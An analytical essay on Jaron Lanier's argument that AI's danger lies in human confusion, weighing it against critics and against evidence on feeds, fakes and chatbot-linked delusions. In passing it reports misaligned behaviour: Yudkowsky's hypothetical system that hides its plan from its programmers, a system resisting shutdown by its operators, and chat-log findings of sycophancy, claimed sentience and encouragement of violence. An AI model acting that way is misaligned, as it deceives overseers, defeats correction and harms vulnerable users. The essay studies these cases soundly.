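# Jaron Lanier's case that the danger of AI is human madness, not alien minds

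## What does Jaron Lanier say the danger of AI is?

Jaron Lanier is an American computer scientist, writer and musician who helped to create virtual reality and has worked at Microsoft since 2006. He thinks artificial intelligence could help to end the human species, but not by outgrowing its makers and turning on them, as machines do in films. *The Guardian* interviewed him in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. According to Landymore, in *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*, Lanier called the question of whether AI will take over the world "ridiculous". The danger he sees is that people will use their technology to become "mutually unintelligible or to become insane", stop acting with enough understanding and self-interest to survive, and die as a result.

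Lanier applies the word "insane" mostly to societies, and his main example is social media. He told the British online magazine UnHerd in May 2023 that the algorithms that choose what people see there are crude and made people in general only slightly more vain, paranoid and irritable, but that this was enough to change politics and mental health. Programs that generate text and images now also make forgery easy. In *Oy, AI*, an essay for the Jewish magazine *Tablet*, Lanier (2023) pointed out that making a fake picture will soon take one typed sentence, while a real one still requires someone to be there with a camera. He told *The Guardian* that extinction might come from fake news made faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale.

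Lanier also worries that people who take a program for a new kind of intelligence may lower their own standards so that it seems clever, and then make bad decisions. In the UnHerd interview, he compared this to Boeing's 737 Max, whose flight-correction system was involved in two crashes that killed hundreds of people. He blames how Boeing sold the system, what it held back about it and how it trained pilots. He expects the same sort of disaster if a company tells people that a chatbot is an intelligent companion they can date and trust. The comparison is weaker than he makes it, because the system itself was also faulty. It took its reading from a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly when that sensor failed.

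Lanier told UnHerd that the people who predict doom are not entirely wrong, and that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code", but only if people first believed too much in the intelligence of the software. Some people have still taken his argument as reassurance. A few months later, Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023), a notice for a television interview, gave his message as "Humanity has nothing to fear". Lanier also sees some good in chatbots. Landymore reports that he thinks they return a little choice and discernment to the user because they give a different answer each time, whereas somebody else controls what a social media feed shows.

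His position contains three claims:

1. AI is best understood as the work of people. A program like ChatGPT recombines what a great many people have written, drawn or recorded, and Lanier calls the product a mash-up. Describing the program as those people's combined work is the *collaboration framing*.
2. Treating the same program as a being causes harm. The *agency framing* describes an AI system as something with aims and a point of view of its own, and Lanier thinks it makes people worse at judging, controlling and regulating the technology.
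3. The remedy is to name and pay the contributors whose work mattered to a given output, a proposal he calls *data dignity*.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Chatbots could damage their users' judgement even if a machine did have a point of view, and paying contributors might be fair even if nobody had ever mistaken a program for a person. The claim about people's work is also odd to test, because Lanier offers it partly as a choice. He told UnHerd that his framing is "equally valid, but actionable", and that whether anyone else, human or machine, has inner experience is a matter of faith. No experiment could refute that, but he also said in the interview that these programs contain no representation of ideas, which is a factual claim that could be wrong.

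### Lanier's career and his employer

Lanier was born in 1960 and enrolled at New Mexico State University at 13. He paid for his undergraduate studies by selling goat's milk and cheese, according to the *Brief Biography of Jaron Lanier* on his website. After a short time at the games company Atari, he ran VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual reality products, from 1984 to 1990. According to Microsoft's profile *Jaron Lanier*, his team there created the first virtual worlds that several people could enter together through headsets, and the first avatars, which represent users in those worlds. From 1999 he was chief scientist at Eyematic, a firm whose face-recognition work later went to Google, so he has worked with machine learning himself. The public knows him better for his books, above all *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*.

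Lanier joined Microsoft in 2006 as "scholar at large". He is now Prime Unifying Scientist in the Office of the Chief Technology Officer, a title that roughly abbreviates to OCTOPUS, and he used to study how octopuses and their relatives think. In a May 2026 *StarTalk* interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by Pangambam (2026), he said that his agreement with Microsoft lets him speak his mind in public, and that the company even encourages him to criticise it, as long as he makes clear that he does not speak for Microsoft.

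Lanier has a conflict of interest. Microsoft sells AI products and has invested heavily in OpenAI. Lanier helps lead the company's development of AI systems, according to the World Science Festival's page *Jaron Lanier*, and he mentions "the bots I work on" in *Oy, AI*. Readers might well be suspicious when someone in that position tells the public that the machine is not the real threat.

In an interview with UnHerd, Lanier conceded that "one is always somewhat compromised," but argued that the industry needs critics inside it as well as outside. He would like Google, Meta and Apple to allow more internal critics. When the interviewer, Florence Read, asked whether his view of AI was just a comforting way to talk, he replied that it requires far more of engineers and regulators than awe at a mysterious new being does.

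In Lanier's favor, he published the core of the argument in 2000, six years before he joined Microsoft, and his remedy would cost companies like Microsoft money. Against him, the public account of the agreement is largely his own, and the industry has not found his message hard to accept. Lanier says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, read his best-known essay on the subject and said he mostly agreed with it.

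### The argument from 2000 to 2026

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", the beliefs that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that computers will soon overtake them. AI, he wrote, is better understood "as a belief system instead of a technology". For example, Americans borrowed money they did not need because the programs that calculate credit ratings reward borrowing, and so, in his view, they made themselves stupid to make the software seem smart. Another example, which annoyed him, was the features in Microsoft Word that guess what the user meant to type. At this stage he thought AI as a whole was an intellectual mistake that kept producing bad software.

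By 2014 he no longer thought so. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI might destroy humanity, and Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, replied that the biggest threat was probably the one "due to AI not actually existing". He now praised the techniques. Translation programs had become useful once engineers fed them huge collections of real translations, and he called that a benefit to the world. But he objected to the mythology, which hid the translators who supplied fresh examples every day and received nothing for them.

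The same essay contains an early version of the insanity argument. A recommendation system suggests films or partners based on people's past choices, but its earlier suggestions influenced many of those choices. After a few rounds, nobody can tell whether the system is measuring taste or creating it. Lanier called the result "mass incompetence", as opposed to Skynet, the computer that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked readers to imagine cheap, 3-D printed assassination drones, first in the hands of terrorists and then under the control of an AI program. He argued that the victims die either way, so society should worry about the drones rather than the program. He added that no algorithm was yet good enough to run such an attack, but he was writing in 2014.

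The economist E. Glen Weyl then became Lanier's regular co-author. In March 2020 they published an essay in *Wired*, "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology", whose title is close to a line from the 2000 manifesto. ChatGPT brought the argument a much larger audience. *Oy, AI* appeared in January 2023, followed by the *Guardian* interview in March and, in April, the *New Yorker* essay that Altman liked, "There is no A.I." Later pieces listed on Lanier's website include "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You" (*The New Yorker*, March 2025) and "The dangerous fantasies driving the quest for super-intelligent AI" (*Nature*, April 2025).

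Lanier was still making this case in 2026. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026) reports that in an April lecture he described AI as "a collaboration of humans" and made fun of the idea of a "super alien angel" that comes to save or kill everyone. He said he was content with the tool itself, but that the culture, economics and politics around it needed to change. According to a column in TechCentral.ie, he noted with some amusement in the *StarTalk* interview in May that chatbots now write fluent defences of data dignity because they were trained on so much text about it.

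Over these 26 years Lanier came to see the software as useful and possibly important rather than as a costly mistake, but he hardly changed his opinion of the belief. Perhaps he saw early on that the harm comes from how people regard computers, whatever the computers can do. Or perhaps he gives too little weight to what they can do, and so could miss a danger that arises only with more capable machines.

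### How engineers build a language model

Deciding between those readings takes some knowledge of how companies make these programs. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers in two main stages.

In the first stage the model learns to predict human text. Engineers gather an enormous amount of writing, the *training data*, and cut it into words and pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece the human author wrote. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program slightly changes all the model's adjustable numbers to reduce the penalty, and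 repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Lanier was roughly describing this stage when he told his audience at Brown University that AI is essentially "doing statistics on word order and distance".

The second stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list. The model generates sixteen versions, a computer tests each one, and four pass. Training then strengthens whatever led to those four. For tasks with no automatic test, such as giving a polite and useful answer, the score usually comes from human raters or from a second model trained to imitate their preferences. Companies commonly add a shorter step between the first and second stages, in which the model studies example conversations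 that people have written.

People contribute differently to the two stages, which matters for Lanier's claim about their work. During prediction, the correct answer always comes from the training data, most of which people wrote. During reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it generated itself, and people contribute the tasks and the scoring.

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train models to work as *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions. For example, an agent might open a file, change a line of code, run the program, read the error message and change the line again. An engineer can call a program an agent in this sense without implying that it is conscious or adopting the agency framing, much as a chemist can speak of a cleaning agent.

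*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues ends its makers or users did not intend. The 2025 paper *Desired behaviors* recounts a well-known example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the system need not hate anyone. Programmers build it to make people smile, and at first it uses kind and ordinary means. A far more capable version might find that drugs produce smiles more efficiently. If the programmers forbid drugs, it might work out that it could re-engineer human brains and hide the plan from the programmers.

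Another 2025 paper, *Extinction of the human species*, lists this worry among three ways AI might cause a global catastrophe. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars; AI might advance fields such as biotechnology faster than anyone can govern them; or a highly capable and imperfectly aligned system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and destroy humanity out of indifference. Lanier's own scenario, in which people lose the ability to understand one another, is not on the list. In *Oy, AI*, he wrote that he finds the non-profit groups that try to stop AI from killing everyone "unintelligible", because he does not think AI is a thing.

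## Why does Lanier say there is no AI?

When Lanier says there is no AI, he means that no new being exists behind the name. In *Oy, AI*, he wrote that what people call AI is a mystification that covers "a new kind of social collaboration facilitated by computers". He does not mean that the programs are fake or useless, and he helps to build them.

Lanier gives four arguments in his essays and interviews that there is no AI, usually without separating them. They concern hidden contributors, the Turing test, religion, and the practical effects of what people believe about AI. A reader can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

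### The hidden contributors

UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), the notice for a recorded talk at Berkeley, describes Lanier's idea as a figure/ground inversion. The term comes from drawings like the one that looks either like a white vase or like two dark faces in profile. People usually put the chatbot in the foreground, as a participant in its own right, and leave those who supplied its data in the background. Lanier swaps the two. Set out in steps, his argument runs like this:

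1. A model's output depends on the work of a very large number of people.
2. The companies that sell the model hide those people from its users.
3. With the people out of sight, the output seems to come from the program alone, so the program looks like an independent being.
4. The appearance of independence is therefore a result of the hiding, and the accurate description of the program is a collaboration.

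His oldest example is machine translation. According to Lanier in *The Myth Of AI*, researchers spent about three decades looking for a compact program that could translate with little more than two dictionaries, and they failed. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere turned to real translations instead. Because the programs still need new translations, Lanier concluded that translators are still needed, unlike the makers of buggy whips once people drove cars. But the linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how people have used that term, reports that after ChatGPT appeared, translators lost work and received offers to correct machine output instead, which pays less and is not correspondingly easier.

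Lanier now often compares a language model to Wikipedia. Boran (2026) summarises the comparison in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*: both are vast documents that many people put together, but the model's contributors had much less say in it and are much harder to see.

Lanier would like AI to resemble the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law and argument. Generations of scholars added their comments to it, and the layout of each page shows who is commenting, so readers can see people disagreeing within a single work. He contrasts this with the golden calf of the Bible, the statue that the Israelites worshipped when they got bored waiting for Moses. In *Oy, AI* he says their mistake was worshipping something they had just made, not making it. His modern calves include corporations, Adam Smith's invisible hand, the Chinese Communist Party, Wikipedia and the latest AI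 programs, all of them groups of people that others treat as a single superior being.

In *The Lanier sphere* (2023), an interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, Lanier described what a Talmud-like AI would do. If someone asked for a picture of a cat in a spacesuit baking a pizza on the moon, the AI would also report that the picture was mostly the work of 14 people, to a lesser extent of another 1,000, and to a still lesser extent of another 10,000. Speaking at Brown University, he gave another reason to keep the names. Scientists, he said, cite one another partly out of fairness, but also because nobody could check what is real without that chain of citations.

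The first two steps of the argument are fairly safe, at least for the stage of training in which a model learns to predict human text. The third is harder to defend, because hiding the contributors cannot be enough to make people see a mind. Wikipedia's articles also hide their contributors unless the reader opens the edit history, which is why Lanier calls it "a bit pseudo-Talmud", yet hardly anyone takes Wikipedia for a mind. Lanier himself noticed that conversation makes the difference. ChatGPT was about as powerful as programs that people could already use, but it was better theatre because it held a conversation.

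The conclusion does not follow either, because a thing can come entirely from other people's work and still act on its own. A child learns every word from somebody else, and nobody infers that the child is a collaboration and therefore not a being. Corporations, which are on Lanier's list of calves, consist of people and can still do things that few of those people want. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) mentions a far worse case of a human system that was hard to control. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

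The vase drawing suggests a more modest conclusion. Both descriptions of it are correct, and the one to use depends on the purpose. The collaboration framing is plainly better for deciding who deserves credit for a picture of a cat, but pointing out the contributors does not show whether it is also better for predicting what a program will do.

### The judge who lowered his standards

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed his famous test in 1950. He began with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and has to work out which is which, while one of them tries to mislead the judge. Turing then replaced the misleading player with a computer and asked whether the judge would be wrong just as often. He offered this as a substitute for asking whether machines can think, which he expected to lead to a dispute over definitions.

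A machine passes the Turing test when the judge can find no difference between it and a person. Lanier objected in the UnHerd interview that perhaps "the judge became stupid". A pass could mean that the machine has improved or that the judge now expects less, so it does not by itself establish that the machine is intelligent. In a podcast for The Creative Process, he added that people are prone to becoming more like computers, for example when they let social media algorithms guide them.

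Lanier exaggerated the purpose of the Turing test when he told UnHerd that a computer that passes is supposed to get equal rights, which Turing did not propose. But his logic is sound. The test only compares a computer with a person, so a pass can't show whether the computer became more intelligent or the person became less so.

Bender's survey includes the classic evidence for Lanier's view. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following a short set of rules. One rule swapped pronouns and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum assumed that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. But his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychologists hoped to use it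 to treat more patients.

So a good deal of a machine's apparent intelligence can come from the person at the keyboard. Bender does not blame that person. She draws on research in linguistics to argue that readers always interpret words by asking what the writer, with that writer's knowledge and beliefs, must have been trying to convey. To do this they have to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do it by reflex, even when a machine produced the text. If she is right, ELIZA's users were reading normally and had not become stupid. This casts doubt on Lanier's hope that a better description of the technology will protect people, because Weizenbaum's secretary presumably had a good description already.

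The argument also applies only where people judge a machine by their impression of it. Lowering human standards can't make a program win at chess or correctly predict a protein's shape, which a laboratory can measure. Chess and protein research never fitted Lanier's description of AI in *Oy, AI* as "the only scientific project defined by theatrical criteria", and reinforcement learning now relies partly on tasks that a computer can mark. Lanier could reply, correctly, that such successes prove ability and not a mind, but then the judge's standards have nothing to do with how capable the machine is.

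Standards can also move in the other direction. Someone who does not want to credit a machine with intelligence can decide after each success that the task never required any. Their opinion then stays the same even as the machine improves, so an observer can't tell from that opinion whether it has improved.

### AI as a religion

Lanier thinks that much of the technology industry treats AI as a religion. In *The Myth Of AI* he said that believers expect a threshold, an end of days, after which a supreme power will run the world, and that they think everyone should be in awe of it. *Oy, AI* adds that the faith promises physical immortality, life inside a computer, abundance for all, and a machine clever enough to repair the climate so that nobody else has to. He had seen the same mood in 2022, when he tried to talk people with little money out of buying NFTs, a sort of digital trading card,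 and they pitied him rather than getting angry.

Lanier then argues that belief in AI benefits the owners of the biggest computers, who can say that translators and other contributors are helping the AI, and keep the money themselves. He compares this to priests telling people that their labour served a god when it really served the priests, and gives the building of the pyramids as an example.

Lanier told Calcalist that engineers believe it because they grew up on films like *Terminator*, and such stories become "a bit like the Torah" to them. Boran reports his blunter explanation, that a young man who earns a lot and thinks he is the centre of the universe will naturally think he is making God. Lanier admits he was much the same at 20.

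Even if all this is true, a superior machine could still be on its way. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Johannes Kepler favoured a sun-centred system partly because he thought the sun represented God the Father, but he was right that the planets go round the sun. A prediction that sounds like prophecy can also be correct. The atomic bomb worked, even though it would have fitted into old stories about fire from heaven.

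The origin of a belief does matter when outsiders treat the belief as evidence. If engineers would expect superhuman machines whether or not any were coming, because of the films they saw as children, then outsiders should not be swayed by how many engineers expect them or how confident they are. But the engineers' reasons would still need an answer. Yudkowsky's story of the machine that programmers build to make people smile depends on a claim about what happens when someone specifies a goal badly, and the films he has seen don't affect whether that claim is true.

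Lanier seems to know this. He used to joke that men build AI out of "womb envy", and he told UnHerd that diagnosing one another this way has some use, but not much. He also told Calcalist that nobody can think without a very large religious or metaphysical frame, and that people who claim to do without one are fooling themselves. By that standard he has a faith too, so he cannot object to the other side merely for having one.

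The point about the elite is less convincing than it looks. A company can use translators' work without paying for it whether or not anyone worships the result. And some of what Lanier counts as mythology would cost the companies money. He refused to sign the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, because he thought it made AI too mystical. But the letter called for the industry to pause for six months, which would not obviously have enriched the owners of the biggest computers.

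Still, powerful people can use the belief as an excuse. Farrell and Shalizi trace it to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 about a coming "Singularity", when AI would quickly surpass human intelligence. They think it is scandalous that a dream from the 1990s still shapes the debate. Shortly after Donald Trump's election to a second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, the project that cut the US federal workforce, whether firing large numbers of experts might endanger national security. The person said it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway. This is one remark from an unnamed person, but it is a good example of what Lanier fears. Even if the forecast were correct, it would be a bad reason to fire the experts, because their work needed doing in the meantime.

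### Faith in people

The argument Lanier relies on most is pragmatic, and he gave its fullest version to UnHerd:

1. Nobody can prove that anyone else, human or machine, has inner experience.
2. Believing in another's inner experience is therefore a matter of faith.
3. When evidence cannot settle a belief, people may choose it for its consequences.
4. Believing in people instead of machines makes people safer, and makes the machines easier to understand and control.
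5. People should therefore put their faith in one another and "demote" the computer.

Lanier compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because there may be a heaven and a hell. He does not accept that argument and is not concerned about heaven or hell, but he wants humanity to continue in this world and would like to "apply faith to us and give us a chance".

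The second step is a larger concession than necessary. People cannot prove that others have inner experience, but they have evidence. Other people have the same kind of brain, grew up in the same kind of way, and pull their hands away from a hot stove. A language model shares none of this. It has only words, which it learned from people who had experiences to describe. People can therefore be more confident about humans than about chatbots without relying on faith.

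Lanier also assumes in the fourth step that faith is scarce, so that people lose whatever faith machines receive. But most people believe that dogs feel pain and do not think less of their neighbours for it. Critics of Pascal have long complained that he considered only one god and ignored the possibility of another who punishes his sort of believer. Lanier similarly omits the harm to a machine if people wrongly believe it has no feelings, and counts only the harm to people if they wrongly believe it does. He may be right that the harm to people is much more important, but he does not compare the two.

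Whether a program can be controlled is a separate question from whether it experiences anything. As far as anyone knows, a chess program experiences nothing, yet it finds the moves that beat its opponent. So someone could agree with Lanier about faith and still worry about what a capable program will do.

A false framing can be useful for its intended purpose and still fail badly outside it. Shooting instructors teach their pupils to treat every gun as loaded, which is an excellent rule even though most of the guns in the room are not loaded. But a soldier who believed that every gun was loaded would go into battle without checking for ammunition.

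Lanier would say that his framing is one of two equally valid ones. That holds as long as both lead people to expect the same behaviour from the program. If engineers with the agency framing expect a system to stop its operators from switching it off, and engineers with the collaboration framing do not, they can run the system to find out. They should then choose between the framings based on the evidence rather than on usefulness. Lanier does not always keep to the pragmatic argument. When he says that the programs contain no representation of ideas, he is giving a reason to think the agency framing is mistaken.

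Both interviewers suspected that Lanier was offering a comforting story. He told UnHerd that his version demands more of people, and said that many of them probably prefer the mystical one because it "lets them off the hook". Calcalist quotes his *New Yorker* essay, in which he wrote that seeing AI as a collaboration "gives us access to the engine room, which is made of people".

Lanier told Calcalist that nobody can define "safety" or "fairness" well enough to turn them into code, but a company can record who asked for a picture and what material went into it. The interviewer brought up a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which had shaken the US stock market two weeks earlier. Lanier thinks that if a picture like that came with such a record, people would see that somebody was trying to scare them and would stop worrying.

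That fairly answers the charge that his framing is comforting, but it doesn't show that the framing is true, since plenty of demanding beliefs are false. He is also wrong to suggest that the agency framing leaves people with nothing to do. The letter he refused to sign asked laboratories to spend the six-month pause developing shared safety protocols.

In the same interview he compared the difficulty of defining harm to the story of a genie who grants three wishes but can interpret even carefully worded ones in a way the wisher did not want. People who worry about misalignment tell that story too. Lanier expects that a detailed history of every output will make the problem disappear. But someone who knows where each output came from still needs to know what the system will do with the next request.

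### Similar arguments from scholars

Some academics take a similar view to Lanier's. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Science*, puts large models in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. It was written by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. Shalizi (2025), the statistician, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as printing did. A social technology condenses what many people know or want into something others can act on. For example, the price of wheat reflects the harvests and appetites of millions of people, but a baker needs to know only the price.

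A language model condenses text in a similar way and loses detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. People find such large systems hard to think about, so they turn them into characters. Farrell and colleagues describe chatbots as successors to earlier characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

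Lanier could agree with almost all of this. But he presents seeing AI as collaboration as one valid option among others, whereas Farrell and colleagues say that seeing the models as agents is a mistake about what they are. Their claim is bolder and easier to test. They write that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and come up with new goals. Large models, they argue, "simply sample and generate text and images", and making them bigger will not change that.

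This description was already doubtful in 2025 and is more so now. Companies now train the same models to work as agents, which act on a changing environment and revise what they do in response. It is harder to say whether they come up with goals of their own. The article also compares the models to library card catalogues, which can't act or revise what they do. Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine could in principle have all the abilities of an agent, because human brains have them. They also accept that people might debate how to deal with such a machine, whereas Lanier finds that debate unintelligible.

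They also disagree with him, at least by implication, about the missing names. A price is useful because it leaves out who bought the wheat. If a language model resembles a price, the contributors' names dropped out when training condensed their text, and no company had to hide them. A Talmud-like model would have to recover those names. Farrell and Shalizi think someone with access to the model and its training data can trace some outputs back to individual texts. But the remedies in the *Science* article are mostly institutions like those that grew up around earlier technologies, such as editors and libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking.

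Bender objects to the term itself. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956, and she thinks it was a marketing term from the start. McCarthy needed a name that would appeal to the funder and distinguish his project from cybernetics. Today people apply it to programs that fold proteins, play chess, translate, match faces and write text. She argues that using one name for all of them lets a salesman use the appeal of a chatbot to sell a quite different product. Bender could also say that there is no AI, but she would mean that the term does not refer to any one kind of thing. Lanier thinks it does refer to something, but that people misdescribe it.

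Her objection works well against, say, a seller who claims that a program can recognise criminals by their faces, though less well against large models. She writes that the various systems are all separate and purpose-built, but a single large model can now translate, write code and describe a photograph. Changing the word does not settle the argument, because people who say "language model" instead of "AI" can still disagree about whether a language model is a collaboration or an agent.

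Bender also counts more hidden people than Lanier does. He is mostly thinking of the writers and artists whose work went into the training data. She includes the badly paid workers who label data and rate answers, and the staff in India who handled payments for Amazon's "just walk out" shops. She also includes the workers in Mexico who take remote control of American self-driving cars when necessary, and a list of sources would not help them.

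Bender doesn't share Lanier's affection for the tool, which she calls a parlour trick. She also wants people to change how they talk about it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to saying that a chatbot makes mistakes or answers questions.

Bender gives an example of the harm that Lanier expects from describing programs as agents. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions about public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender points out that these decisions are either purely mechanical, in which case officials can automate them, or require judgement, in which case the politicians are avoiding a job that voters gave them. She thinks the second is far more likely. Calling the program a minister also makes it harder to see who set it up and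 who should answer for a bad contract.

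## Can AI drive people insane, as Lanier fears?

Bender worries that giving a program the title of minister lets politicians avoid responsibility. Lanier fears something far worse, that people will lose touch with reality and with one another. Stover (2023) wrote in *Will AI make us crazy?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that few people in technology or healthcare were thinking about whether chatbots could drive anyone mad, and named Lanier as an exception. Psychiatrists, psychologists and economists have since searched medical records and run large experiments, so there is now some evidence on whether he is right.

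### From bad software to extinction

Lanier has not set out the argument in one place, but he names four things that he expects to damage people's minds.

The oldest of the threats to sanity that Lanier describes is the social media feed, which gives people small doses of vanity, paranoia and irritability. He told UnHerd that the harm is especially bad in poor parts of the world. In *Oy, AI*, he describes what people in the industry call "reality collapse", when nobody can tell whether a text, picture or video came from anything real. He thinks people must perceive reality often enough to keep science and decent societies going, though not all the time. He also worries about chatbots that companies sell as friends or lovers.

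His remaining worry is that people defer to software they overrate. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier attributed this to good manners. He argued that people spend their childhoods learning to get along with others, so they tend to go along with a program's predictions of what they like or its advice on what to do. His example was Netflix, which had few films to stream in 2014. He thought its recommendations mainly distracted customers from the small selection, and that customers took the program for intelligent because many of the films were fine.

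He says much less about how any of this leads to extinction. His interviews suggest a route like this:

1. Software makes people slightly more hostile, isolated and confused about what is true.
2. People overrate the software, so they do not correct the damage.
3. Groups end up with such different pictures of the world that they can no longer understand one another.
4. A society in this condition fails to deal with a danger it could otherwise have survived, such as a war.

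Lanier is firmest when he warns against overrating the software and vaguest about the final danger. In the UnHerd interview, he came closest to specifying that danger when he worried that China might use TikTok data on the morning of an invasion of Taiwan. On this account, AI would weaken people's defences against other dangers, much as AIDS leaves patients to die of pneumonia, and need not kill anybody itself.

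### The bookshop that measured itself

Lanier's most precise argument about feeds, which he made in 2014 without giving figures, is that a recommendation system cannot distinguish measuring people's tastes from manipulating them.

Suppose readers like two books, A and B, equally well, but 60% of them choose whichever book an online shop shows first. If the shop shows A first, then after 1,000 readers, 600 have chosen A and 400 have chosen B. That is more than six standard deviations from an even split, so a statistician who ignored the order of the books would conclude with great confidence that readers prefer A. The shop's program therefore keeps A at the top, and after another 1,000 readers the totals are 1,200 and 800. The additional data makes the false conclusion look even more certain. If the program had started with B at the top, the data would have favored B just as strongly.

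The same program can keep the better book in second place. Suppose readers prefer A, so that 65% choose it when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If the shop starts with B at the top, B wins by 550 to 450 and stays there.

Lanier concluded that nobody can know how much a system like Amazon's measures and how much it manipulates, because it has influenced almost everyone it observes. This is too strong, because the shop can randomly choose which book each reader sees first. In the original example, about 300 of the 500 readers who see A first will choose it, as will about 200 of the 500 who see it second. In total, about 500 of the 1,000 readers choose A, so the false preference disappears.

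Randomizing the order can't undo older influence, though. If readers like thrillers because the shop has been showing them thrillers since they were children, a test with a random order will accurately measure a taste the shop created. Lanier was also talking about this when he said most of the people in the data had grown up inside the system. He is right that no test on today's readers can recover what they would have liked without that influence.

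*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) applied the idea to politics. A ranking that rewards engagement moves up whatever people have already clicked on, so more people see and click on it. In a controlled experiment, combining this reward with personalisation led people to consume more extreme content and divided the audience further.

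### Do feeds make people hostile?

Researchers can now test this on real feeds without the platforms' permission by using a browser extension that reorders posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* describes one such study. Users came to dislike the other party more when the extension moved up posts that expressed hatred of that party or hostility to democracy, and less when it moved those posts down.

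The newest large field experiment is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Survey companies recruited 9,386 adult social media users between July and October 2024, before the American presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' usual ranking, and everyone else received one of five alternatives, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. Polarisation fell, and users' good experiences and time spent on the platforms also changed by a statistically significant amount. Mental health and support for political violence showed no statistically significant change.

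Lanier is right that the order of posts affects how much people dislike their opponents, but the evidence for the rest of his claim is weaker. The trial's sample of more than 9,000 was large enough to detect quite small effects, so a statistically significant result is not necessarily a large one. The trial also gives no support to the idea that feeds change mental health.

These experiments would probably miss some of what Lanier has in mind. They change the feed for some users but leave their friends, newspapers and politicians as they were. If feeds had made a whole country angrier, users with and without the changed feed would both be living in it, and comparing them would not show the effect. Lanier could therefore be right about a larger effect, but he would need other evidence for it.

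Feeds are also an awkward example for Lanier, because hardly anyone thinks a feed is a being, so whatever harm feeds do doesn't depend on people seeing AI as a being. The experimenters reduced hostility by reordering posts, without changing anyone's opinion about what AI is.

### Will fakes make reality collapse?

Lanier's case for reality collapse depends on fakes becoming easier to produce than records of real events. Fakes may well come to outnumber those records, but that doesn't mean people will believe them.

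Written lies have always been as easy to produce as written truth. People cope, imperfectly, by asking who wrote something and whether that person has been reliable. If they learned to treat photographs the same way, they would be roughly where everyone was before photography, and those societies were not insane. But they would lose valuable evidence. A video of a policeman beating a prisoner can convince people who would never take the prisoner's word for it, and once convincing fakes are common, the policeman can say the video is fake.

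Cheap fakes therefore seem more likely to make people distrustful than deluded. People could still become mutually unintelligible, as Lanier predicts, if each group comes to trust only its own sources. The worst period may be the adjustment, while people still believe pictures out of habit, as traders did when they sold shares after the false report of an explosion near the Pentagon. Both this prediction and Lanier's are guesswork.

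### AI psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with hallucinations or delusions (beliefs held whatever the evidence). Journalists use "AI psychosis" for delusions that begin or get worse while someone uses a chatbot heavily. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, points out that this is not an established diagnosis, and that the evidence so far cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

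Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) took the closest look at such cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

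Many of these people came from a support group, so we can't tell from the logs how common such cases are. The study also didn't include contented users for comparison, so the 80% may partly reflect how chatbots talk to everyone.

One of its findings fits Lanier's argument unusually well. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, often close to declarations of love or friendship. The idea that the AI was an agent was part of the delusion, and it came from the product itself. Such messages were more common in long conversations, though it is not clear whether they kept people talking or whether people who talked for longer got more of them.

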